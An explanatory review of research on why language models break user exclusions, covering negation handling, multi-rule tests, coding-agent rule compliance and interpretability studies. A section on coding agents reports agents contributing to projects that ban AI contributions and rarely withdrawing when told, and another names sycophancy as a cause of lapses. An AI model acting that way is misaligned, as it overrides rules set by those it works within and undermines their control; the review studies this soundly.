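# Why language models bring back options a user has excluded

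## What an exclusion asks of a language model

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. Users often tell them to leave something out of the reply, such as a word, a topic, an ingredient or a software library. Such an instruction is an exclusion (research papers tend to call it a "negative constraint"), and what it rules out is the excluded option. Sometimes the model produces a lapse, which is an output that contains the excluded option or acts on it while the exclusion still holds.

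Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they dislike jazz. A few messages later they ask for a weekend plan in New Orleans, and the reply proposes two evenings in jazz clubs. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to introduce PrefEval, a test of how well chatbots keep to users' preferences. The default answer is the one the model would most likely produce if the user had excluded nothing, and here it would include jazz, one of the city's main attractions. An exclusion that already agrees with the default answer, such as no skiing in New Orleans, requires almost no change to it.

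Requests to leave things out are common. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts, the written instructions that software sends to a language model, from public code on GitHub. About 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction, which tells the model what not to do. Negative instructions made up only 7% of all instructions, since the average prompt contains nearly seven instructions. Of the negative instructions, 89.5% were constraints or restrictions, and only 0.5% were the core of the task. One prompt asks for a plan for learning to program and adds "Do not include learning of languages that I have already used", which is the same kind of request as the New Orleans one.

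The 31% is only a rough estimate of how common exclusions are. It counts instructions such as "don't make the answers too long", which rule out no particular option, and misses exclusions phrased positively, such as an order to use only the supplied documents. A language model labelled the instructions, but when one expert checked 100 prompts by hand, the negative label was right for 98.6% of the instructions. The sample covers Python files that use two popular programming interfaces, and it includes no private company code and few conversations. For conversations, the nearest figure comes from *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the constraints in 7,523 requests that real users had typed to chatbots into eight types. "Include / Avoid" was among the most common types, but *WildIFEval* did not count requests to include and requests to avoid separately.

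### How a model writes a reply

A language model processes text as tokens and produces them one at a time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, defines tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. After "On Saturday night, head to a", "jazz" may have a high probability and "bowling" a low one.

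A language model computes each token's probability from raw scores called logits. Influences on a word add up in its logit, which is hard to see from the probability alone. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. If a token's logit rises and the other logits stay the same, its log-odds rise by exactly the same amount. The same reduction in log-odds can nearly rule out a word in one sentence but leave it very likely in another. For example, an instruction that lowers the log-odds of "jazz" by 3 reduces its probability from 50% to about 5%, but from 99% only to about 83%.

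The context is all the text the model can read when it writes the next token: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and the model's earlier replies. The user's dislike of jazz can affect a later reply only through this text. Products that store notes about a user put those notes back into the context. The context has a maximum length. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds it, OpenAI cuts the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

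A language model converts its context into logits through a stack of layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies banned words by examining the internals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word and brings that information forward. The feed-forward part then transforms the information using associations stored during training. Both parts add their results to a running total, which the model converts into logits at the end. Because the contributions add, a researcher can estimate by how many units a given layer's attention raised or lowered the logit for "jazz".

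In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Writing about New Orleans often mentions jazz, so the model learns to associate the two at this stage. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good replies, and on judgments about which of two replies is better. This later training accounts for most of the model's tendency to treat "no jazz, please" as an instruction to follow rather than simply as text to continue.

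### Leaving out and putting in

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) divides rules into two classes. A commission rule requires the model to produce something, such as a given incident number in every response. An omission rule requires it to avoid something it would otherwise tend to do, such as using bullet points. An exclusion is an omission rule, and the two classes differ in ways that don't depend on how clearly the user wrote the rule.

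The rule about the incident number is satisfied once the number appears anywhere in the reply, but the rule against bullet points has to hold at every step until the reply ends. Suppose a long travel plan has 50 places where "jazz" could naturally come up, and the chance of a slip at each is 1%. If the slips are independent, the chance of a clean plan is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. In real text they aren't independent, because a plan that has settled on museums leaves fewer openings for music, but longer outputs still give an exclusion more chances to fail. An exclusion also doesn't specify what should replace the thing it removes. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of rules for writing software, suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" for roughly this reason, since the second form requires the model to suppress a solution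 already under way.

A successful exclusion leaves nothing in the response to check for. An operator can search for a required incident number, but one who monitors only required strings will not notice when the bullet points return. If a New Orleans plan omits jazz, the exclusion may have worked, or the model may have been about to recommend food and architecture anyway. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this ambiguity can be by having two open models play, in Italian, the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. Even when the models were not given the forbidden words, 34.0% of the descriptions from Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules, as did 24.7% of those from gpt-oss-20b with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A compliance rate therefore includes replies to which the ban made no difference,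 and it means little without such a baseline.

### Kinds of exclusion

Exclusions differ in what they rule out, and with that in what a person or program must recognize in order to notice a lapse.

| Excluded option | Example | Evidence of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Describe Paris without the word "France" | A string of letters |
| Topic | No jazz in the weekend plan | Any passage on the subject, however worded |
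| Item | No walnuts in the recipe | The item under any of its names |
| Method | A web page without inline styling | The way the solution works |
| Action | Never forward customer data | What the system did, whatever it wrote |

Much of the research concerns the first row, because a short program can check it. Results about banned words may not apply to the other rows. A model can satisfy a ban on the word "jazz" by writing "Dixieland", which would not help the traveller.

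Exclusions also differ in how long they last. Rana's cover a single one-word answer, whereas Gamage's rules apply for a whole working session. A user can also rule something out by turning it down, without giving an order. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, study models that try to improve a software agent by choosing from a catalog of 40 named edits. The models see which edits have already failed, but in the ordinary version of the task no sentence forbids trying them again. The researchers use the word "compliance" only for cases with an explicit prohibition. "I don't like jazz" falls between an explicit prohibition and none, because it is a remark about taste that the model has to infer applies to a travel plan.

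### Kinds of lapse

The clearest violation is a repeat of the exact item the user excluded, such as the banned word, the rejected edit or the jazz club. Chen and colleagues chose a catalog so that every repeat would be exact and could be identified by name. In other studies, the researchers have to decide what counts. Rana counts "Paris" as a violation but not "Parisian". Candussio and colleagues told their models to avoid every word built on the same root as a forbidden one, and they report exact and related forms separately. A reply that used only a related form could therefore pass Rana's test but fail theirs. Synonyms are less closely tied to the excluded word, and detecting them requires a list or a judge who understands the text.

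Options closely related to the excluded one are even harder to judge. A blues bar is not a jazz club, and some people who dislike jazz enjoy the blues. Whether a brass-band parade breaks the exclusion depends on what the user dislikes about jazz, which the user has not said. A strict scorer will therefore find more lapses than a lenient one in the same outputs.

A reply that opens with "Since you don't enjoy jazz, I've left out the clubs" violates a ban on the word "jazz". If the user only banned the topic, the reply is probably good service, but a program that searches for the word will wrongly count it as a violation. Conversely, a reply may acknowledge the preference correctly and then recommend something that violates it, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a separate category.

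### When the excluded option may return

A model may rightly bring back an excluded option if the user changes their mind. Under OpenAI's rule for its models, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same authority if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. A request for a New Orleans plan does not by itself cancel the remark about jazz. If a shop has told its assistant not to bring up competitors, a customer's question about them does not lift the exclusion, because the shop's instruction has more authority.

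People's preferences also change without their saying so. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on conversations in which an event in the user's life implies a new preference before the user states it, as when someone who avoided jazz takes up the trumpet. In other cases, the preference is unchanged but does not apply. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" according to the recipient, the task or the question. If a user who hates jazz is planning a weekend for a friend who loves it, a plan without jazz would be over-exclusion, which means leaving out more than the user asked.

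Finally, a request may be impossible to answer without the excluded option. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, wrote 444 deliberately impossible requests, including one that forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". OpenAI instructs its model to say explicitly what it cannot do in such cases and then follow the remaining instructions, or to decline if there is no way to proceed. It is still a fault for a model to bring back the excluded option without saying so, because the user gets no chance to choose which rule to drop.

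### Candidate causes

Every explanation researchers have proposed could account for a model suggesting a jazz club in a New Orleans plan after the user excluded jazz clubs, so one such lapse isn't enough to choose between them. The explanations differ in what should happen when someone changes the wording, the city, the length of the conversation or the final request.

Perhaps the model misreads negation, so that "no jazz" affects the output much as "jazz" would. If so, the lapse rate should differ between "not", "without" and "except", and it should fall when the request is phrased positively ("only food and museums"). The same model should also make mistakes with negation in plain comprehension questions unrelated to travel planning.

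Strong habits from training would produce the same lapse even in a model that handles negation perfectly well. On this account, excluding jazz makes the model less likely to suggest it, but not by enough to change the default answer. Lapses should increase with semantic pressure (P0), Rana's measure of how probable the excluded word was before the exclusion. Jazz should therefore come back more often in a plan for New Orleans than in one for Reykjavik, however the user phrases the exclusion.

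Naming an excluded option may itself make a model more likely to produce it, an effect called priming. If priming is at work, some kinds of output should include jazz more often after "no jazz" than after no mention of music at all, including kinds where jazz was unlikely to begin with. A ban that avoids naming the option should lead to fewer lapses. Copying is a related effect. It would make options already in the conversation, including the model's own rejected suggestions, return more often than equally attractive options that nobody has mentioned.

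If the cause is dilution, the exclusion works at first but loses influence as the context grows. Lapses should then become more frequent, even when the added text has nothing to do with music, and repeating the exclusion should restore compliance. Truncation also makes lapses more frequent as a conversation gets longer, but it does so by removing the instruction from the context altogether. Asking the model what the user dislikes can distinguish the two. After truncation, the model no longer has the text it needs to answer, but under dilution it may restate the exclusion correctly and still break it.

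The remaining candidate is pressure from later requests. Jazz clubs fit a request like "Show me the city's most famous nightlife", and a model may follow that request over an earlier exclusion. One possible source of this pressure is sycophancy, which means giving users what seems to please them at the moment at the expense of accuracy or of what they asked for. If sycophancy is the cause, lapses should follow requests that the excluded option would satisfy and become more common as the user grows more insistent, while neutral text of the same length should have no such effect. The model should also leave jazz out immediately after the user says "no jazz", because that is what would please the user then.

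## How often current models break exclusions

In studies published in 2026, the share of cases in which models broke an exclusion ranged from 1 or 2%, for bans on digits or on a single word in a short text, to 100%, for software agents working on projects that ban contributions from AI. The newest models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of the studies covers models released after September 2026.

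### Bans within a single request

Vasileva asked 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for short texts that had to obey between one and twelve rules. For example, a request might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs that uses the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" and avoids a given letter. The rules came from a pool of 36 kinds, all of which a simple program can check without using another language model. The software discarded contradictory combinations of rules, except in requests that were deliberately impossible. The experiment included 369,753 checks in total.

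With one rule, the models succeeded in 70.7% of requests. With eight, they followed all the rules in only 5.7% of requests, although they followed each individual rule about 41% of the time. The average pass rate per rule closely followed the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of rules in the request, so each extra rule reduced the rate by about 8% of its previous value. A model that broke one rule was only slightly more likely to break another (the average correlation was 0.067), so the chance of following all the rules is close to the product of the chances of following each one.

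Multiplying the chances of following each rule only works for a single model and a specific set of rules. If eight independent rules each had a 41% chance of being followed, all eight would be followed in fewer than 0.1% of requests. The observed rate is higher, at 5.7%, because the average mixes reliable models with unreliable ones and easy rules with hard ones. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed every rule in at least half of its requests with up to six rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

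The models followed some exclusions more reliably than most other rules. They left out a single banned word in 98% of requests when that was the only rule, and in 90% of all requests that included such a ban. For a ban on digits, the figures were 99% and 83%. The models nearly always wrote the required number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40% of the time overall. As with the Taboo descriptions, the rates for banned words somewhat overstate how well the models follow the ban, because some replies would have left the word out anyway.

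Avoiding a banned letter was much harder. The models succeeded in 47% of requests when this was the only rule and in 51% overall, so the difficulty comes from the ban itself rather than the other rules. The banned letters ranked between fifth and fifteenth in frequency in English. A letter that makes up 3% of ordinary text would appear about seven times in a 50-word passage. To avoid it, a model has to reject a large part of its vocabulary while choosing whole tokens rather than single letters.

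In 70.6% of the genuine violations, the letter first appeared in the first fifth of the response. Vasileva concludes that models use the letter almost at once or not at all, instead of following the rule less closely as the response goes on. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a model unaffected by the ban would also use a common letter early.

When an exclusion conflicted with a requirement in the impossible requests, the models sometimes followed the requirement and sometimes the exclusion. If a required word contained the banned letter, they included the word 73% of the time and never kept the ban. But when a ban on digits conflicted with an order to include certain numbers as digits, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never fulfilled the order.

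### Refusals and explanations that count as failures

Vasileva sorted all 5,267 banned-letter failures by what the model did. In 4,022 of them, the model attempted the text and used the letter. In 989, it declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. Another 210 responses broke the rule by restating it, as in "this text avoids the letter k". The remaining 46 resulted from the way the program handled capital letters. If only the genuine attempts count, the lapse rate for letters falls from about 49% to about 37%.

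The correction lowers the failure count far more for some models than for others. GPT-5.2 had 493 failures and Llama 3.1 405B had 511, but only 50 of GPT-5.2's were genuine attempts that used the banned letter, while all of Llama's were. GPT-5.2's other failures were mostly refusals. These are still faults, because the software had screened the requests for known contradictions, but they don't bring back an excluded option without telling the user.

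Notes added after a correct answer caused a similar problem. Vasileva audited an earlier version of the test and found essays that contained no "j" but ended with a note saying that the writer had avoided the letter "j". Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the letter rule. The final version therefore asks models to mark where the answer begins and ends, and scores only the text between the marks. The audit found no errors in the check for banned words, so those rates don't need this correction.

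A program that checks only for what an exclusion names can also overstate success. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed specific words. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, than in texts the same companion wrote without the ban. Unlisted sensory words remained more than twice as common as in the human participants' messages. The ban also named the ellipsis, which still appeared in 13.0% of the companion's reactive responses. These figures come from one open-weight model, after the developers had strengthened the ban twice.

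### Rules for software agents

Many open-source projects now have written rules about contributions from software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 reported faults to fix in 49 of these projects. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

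Two of the four kinds of rule restrict what the agent may do. One bans AI contributions outright, and the other reserves a step for a human, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal of a change). The other two require the agent to take an extra step, either disclosing that AI did the work or running certain checks before submitting. The researchers first left the agents to find the rules themselves. In other runs, they copied the relevant rule into a file that the agent's software loads automatically. Finally, if an agent had broken a rule in the first runs, they sent it one message naming the rule and asking for a correction.

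| Rule | Compliance unaided | Rule quoted in a loaded file | Corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

The ranges run from the worst agent to the best. In most of the cases behind the zeros in the first column, the agent had never seen the rule. In runs where the software did not load the rule automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 cases. Of the 248 violations in those runs, 242 happened without the agent opening the file. Those 242 violations don't measure how well a model keeps an exclusion it has read.

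The other two columns are better evidence on that point. When a loaded file quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did. When a message named the ban and asked the agents to withdraw, the four together withdrew in 13 of 117 cases. Failure to read the rules therefore explains most of the unaided violations, but reading them would have prevented few violations of the ban.

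The 0% result is not a general measure of how models handle exclusions, for several reasons. The ban came from the project, but the user had asked for the fault to be fixed, so an agent that went ahead was following the user's wishes over the project's. Nothing left the test environment, where a saved change and a written description stood in for a real submission. An agent counted as compliant only if it said it was declining because of the project's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, but only because it had failed to solve the task or had abandoned it. The samples are also small. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%, and zero out of nine, the usual result for reserved steps, is compatible with a rate of up to 33.6%.

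Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it, and that stronger models resist more. The table supports the first claim well. The second is based partly on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in none of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

Agents do much better with exclusions that leave the task intact. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the texts an agent reads. Some rules forbade an action, such as leaving generated cache files behind, or capped a quantity. The agents broke these rules 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than rules that required an action or set a minimum, which they broke 23.8% of the time.

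Whether a rule opposed the default answer mattered more. To find out what agents do by default, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule, and they used existing annotations for rules where this evidence was missing. All 12 models scored lower on rules that opposed their defaults than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The overall score includes the rules that opposed defaults, which make up about half of the verdicts and lower it. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the average gap is about 12 points.

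The absolute rates in *Harness-IF* are less certain than these comparisons. GPT-5.2 was a judge in nearly 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both reached a clear verdict. But the effect of defaults does not depend on the judge. Among rules that a program could check by itself, the gap between the scores on all rules and on those opposing the default averaged 13.1 points.

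### Where the instruction stands

In a separate pilot experiment, Huang and colleagues tested how the placement of a rule affects whether an agent follows it. They put two incompatible style rules in different places, then swapped them, to see which one the agent followed. Agents gave equal priority to rules in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the project file and the user's own message. Rules in tool descriptions came next, and rules in descriptions of skills, which are reusable procedures for the agent, came last. The user's message did not rank first alone, as it would have if agents always followed the latest instruction. The pilot used four pairs of rules and nine older models, and only six of the models showed exactly this order when considered individually.

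Without such a conflict, the order was different. Agents in the main experiment kept 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions, 79.1% of those in project files and 73.6% of those in system prompts. They kept only 54.5% of the rules in the user's message, but every rule placed there happened to oppose the default, so this doesn't mean that agents pay less attention to users. Unlike in the pilot, the researchers also did not rotate the same rules through all the places.

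The pilot suggests that an exclusion in a project file can be as effective as one in a direct message. The runs by Yang and colleagues add the condition that the agent has to load the file, so a rule in a contribution guide has no effect if the agent never opens the guide.

### Options that someone has already turned down

Unlike the rules described so far, the exclusions in the catalog experiment by Chen and colleagues arose during the task, when an edit the model had proposed failed a test. In runs of 30 rounds, three open models (Gemma 4 26B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B) proposed a visibly failed edit again in 329 of 924 rounds, or 36%. Mistral did so in about two thirds of its rounds. The other two did so in about a fifth, roughly the rate expected from choosing at random from the menu.

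In a fixed test before the rounds, the same models repeated a failed edit in only 5 of 180 cases. Most of the failed edits in that test were ones the models had shown no tendency to choose. The edits that failed during the rounds were ones the models had chosen themselves, and the models still tended to choose them when the researchers removed the history of results. A test that excludes arbitrary options can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model will return to an excluded option that it would otherwise choose.

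The rate of repeats fell from 30% to 9% when the researchers took situations from the rounds and added a sentence listing the edits already in use or rejected. It fell to 3% when they also added "Do not propose any of them".

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, by a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines how models handle a user's rejection of an idea. Its test, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool use. In one task, a user buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The correct total is $300, and a model that still acts on the rejected idea will answer $150.

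Across eight models, average accuracy was 55.4% when the conversation ran without interruption and 47.4% when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Part of this drop comes from the additional messages. When the user asked two clarifying questions instead, accuracy was 51.0%, so the rejected proposal accounts for less than half of the eight-point drop. Adding a proposal and its rejection reduced accuracy even when a single message contained the whole task, from 91.7% to 84.2%.

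Some answers that were right in the uninterrupted conversation were wrong after the rejection, and the rejected content appeared in 59.6% of these new errors. The drop in accuracy implies that new errors affected at least 8% of the conversations, so the rejected option came back in a wrong answer in very roughly 5% of conversations or more. This estimate combines an error analysis of ten models with accuracy figures from eight, and some answers may mention the rejected value without using it.

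Newer models were also affected. GPT-5.6 Luna lost nearly 15 points on the mathematics tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 lost none, but both lost between six and eight points on programming and on database queries. Accuracy fell further with more rejections. In four models, it fell by 20.8 points after the user had proposed and rejected four changes, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification.

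### Why the rates differ so much

| Excluded option | Who or what ruled it out | Exclusion not kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits, as the only rule | User | 1% | Vasileva |
| One word, as the only rule | User | 2% | Vasileva |
| One letter, as the only rule | User | 53%, including refusals | Vasileva |
| Ellipsis in a companion's replies | Operator | 13% | *Where the Evidence Lives* |
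| Forbidden or capped actions in coding | Operator, project or user | 21% | Huang and colleagues |
| Edits that failed a test, no explicit ban | Test results | 36% of rounds | Chen and colleagues, edit catalog |
| Failed edits, with an explicit ban | Test results and a written ban | 3% | Chen and colleagues, edit catalog |
| A change the user proposed and rejected | User | Very roughly 5% or more | Chen and colleagues, Intent-Eval |
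| Contributing to a project that bans AI | Project | 100% unaided, 90–100% with the ban quoted | Yang and colleagues |

Only the Intent-Eval figure concerns an option that a user considered and turned down, and that option was the user's own idea, not the model's. The edit catalog contains the model's own suggestions, but a test rejected them, not a user. The other rows concern letters, words, punctuation and rules of conduct, so none of these rates directly measures how often a chatbot will propose jazz clubs again to a user who has already rejected them.

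How often models break an exclusion depends partly on how much it removes. A banned word usually has a substitute, so the rest of the sentence can stay the same. A banned letter rules out a large share of the words the model might use. A ban on contributing leaves the agent with nothing to deliver, even though its user asked for a working repair.

The rates also depend on whether the model already tended to choose the excluded option. This is why the same three models almost never repeated a failed edit in the fixed test but often did in their own rounds, and why all 12 models in *Harness-IF* did worse on rules that went against their defaults.

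## Whether models understand "not", "without" and "except"

The simplest explanation for a lapse is that the model misreads the exclusion. Early language models often treated a sentence and its negation alike. Tests from 2026 suggest that current models usually register a negation, but it often changes their preferences too little to change the answer.

### Early models and inverse scaling

BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 to fill gaps in sentences, could complete both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues) describes negation as a major bottleneck for models of this type. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Kassner and Schütze argued in 2020 that pretraining does not teach negation well enough, but later work found that some of these models were sensitive to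 it when the text gave enough context.

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested whether larger models do better. They gave each model questions from nine datasets with two versions of the instruction, such as one asking for "the correct answer" and one asking for "the incorrect answer". The GPT-3 and OPT models they tested had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models tended to do worse on the reversed instructions in all nine datasets, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern.

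Inverse scaling occurred here because the larger models knew more answers, not because they understood the instruction less. Suppose a model ignores the word "incorrect" and always picks the answer it considers right. If it knows 60% of the answers, it scores 60% on the original instructions and 40% on the reversed ones. A larger model that knows 90% scores 90% and 10%. The average is 50% in both cases. Jang and colleagues found averages close to 50% throughout, so the larger models ignored the instruction about as much as the smaller ones did.

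Three 13-year-olds did the same task on a sample of the questions. Even with the best method for improving the models, their average score was 31.3 percentage points below the children's. Training on reversed instructions raised the models' scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on the original ones, so the average again stayed near 50%.

The reversed instructions used the words "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural", never "not", and asking for such an answer is a stranger request than asking a model to leave something out. The trend also did not hold for all later models. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that performance on negation could fall and then rise with model size, as model families and prompting methods improved.

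### Agreeing and disagreeing with "should not"

Many tests of negation ask a model to agree or disagree with a statement. A model that tends to give one of the two replies regardless of the statement can then appear not to understand negation. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used this format to test 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should rob the store and, separately, with the proposal that he should not. The researchers collected 30 replies to each wording and also tested two longer wordings that changed more than the negation.

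In Elkins and Chun's tests, four small open models mostly disagreed with proposals, whether worded with "should" or "should not". They agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so their endorsement rate for "should not" was 77%. That figure can make it seem that the models recommended whatever the sentence prohibited.

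This pattern is the opposite of a bias towards agreeing. A model would produce it if it ignored the word "not", or if it understood the word but tended to answer "disagree" to everything. The agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

If a model's verdicts are consistent, its agreement rates for "should" and "should not" add up to about 100%. Rejecting both can be consistent if the action is considered optional, but human readers found this view in only one of 198 replies. The sum averaged about 46% for the small open models, 92% for commercial models from the United States and 116% for models from China, but it varied widely between dilemmas. In the robbery case, the American models agreed 40% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not.

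The human readers also found that the scoring exaggerated the problem. Of the 102 replies in their sample that it counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it in their reasoning. The response format required a verdict before any explanation, so a model could answer "disagree" and then give reasons for the other side. Verdict and reasoning contradicted each other in 32% of the sampled replies from the small open models, compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial groups. Based on the human readings, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine endorsement across all models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", which eliminates the large rise under negation.

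The audit is better evidence that verdicts given without reasoning are unreliable than that models misunderstand prohibitions. Reasoning before answering seems to help. For Grok 4.1, it reduced the largest difference in endorsement between any two of the four wordings from 47 points to 20. The models also judged someone else's conduct rather than obeying an instruction, and Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether the instability carries over to instructions.

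### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Open-ended questions avoid the problem because they give the model nothing to agree with. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to ordinary questions, producing ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. Their dataset contains 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions about facts, short logical problems and pictures.

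For each of eight models, Yoon and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in the plain version. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim object to earlier tests because a wrong answer to a negated question may reflect missing knowledge rather than a misread negation. Yoon and colleagues' restriction deals with this objection.

The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. One would expect the opposite if the models used their knowledge of the answer to decide what to leave out.

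Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, which made errors more likely when the usual answer was the one to avoid. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases where its usual answer differed from the original answer, but in only 34% where the two were the same. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will have the most difficulty when the country is France.

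The high rates may be partly due to how odd the questions are. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but not that they were natural. Unlike most exclusions, the questions also don't name the excluded answer. "Name a Spanish city other than Madrid" would be closer to what users ask, and a model might handle it better.

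### A negation that registers but does not prevail

Zhou and colleagues tested how negation affects six open models' preferences between two candidate answers. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", and compared the answers' logits. The correct answer had the higher logit for 92% to 97% of the plain prompts, but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

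Both results can hold at once. Suppose that the logit of "bird" is 4 units above that of "dog" after "can fly", and 1 unit above it after "cannot fly". The model has responded to the negation, which shifted its preference 3 units towards "dog". But "bird" still has the higher logit, so the model will most likely complete the sentence with it.

Zhou and colleagues traced how this shift happens in two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention in the early layers carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then brings a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For "not gas", this representation raises the logit of "solid". In over 80% of examples, the researchers found words that fit the negated phrase among those whose logits rose most. The same layers also lowered the logits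 of words related to the excluded concept, but the researchers found this in only a little over 30% of examples.

Attention in some later layers works against the negation by making words associated with the un-negated phrase more likely, such as "bird" for "fly". When the researchers cut off attention to earlier words from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 51% to 68% in Llama and from 45% to 66% in Mistral. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, but they show that the models contained information pointing to the right answer.

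Yoon and colleagues attribute a model's repetition of its original answer under negation to a weak correction rather than a separate process that overrides the correction. In Gemma 3 12B, one part of the attention that helps retrieve the original answer normally focuses on words such as "Spain". Under negation, the share of attention on these words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original. Doubling the changes that negation made to a selected set of units in the feed-forward layers stopped the model from repeating the original answer in about 41% of the failed cases.

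These two explanations differ on why the model still gives the original answer, but in both, the negation affects the computation even when the model fails. This evidence comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of GPT or Claude models in the same way.

### Applying a stated meaning of "not"

A model could also understand "not" perfectly well but give it a different meaning from the one the user had in mind. Suppose Ann works on Monday if Ben does not, and Ben works if Ann does not. Two rotas fit these rules, one with Ann and one with Ben. Whether the rules imply that Ann works depends on how one treats negation:

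- If a claim has to hold in at least one consistent rota, the answer is yes.
- If it has to hold in every consistent rota, the answer is no.
- If claims that depend on such a loop count as undetermined, there is no definite answer.
- If "not" means that an attempt to prove the claim has failed, a program that tries to prove it goes round the loop forever.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply whichever of these meanings the prompt specifies. It used 120 generated logic puzzles written in ordinary sentences, and logic-solving software computed the correct answer under each meaning. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly under all four meanings. The older o4-mini scored between 81% and 100% depending on the meaning, and three open models scored between 31% and 74%.

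Models cannot get a perfect score here by habitually saying yes, because the correct answer to the same puzzle changes with the stated meaning. The weaker models did show signs of this habit. Some puzzles have no consistent account, so any claim is true in "every" account, because there is no counterexample, but true in none. On 30 such puzzles, two of the open models answered 23 and 25 correctly when the answer was yes, but only 3 and 2 when it was no.

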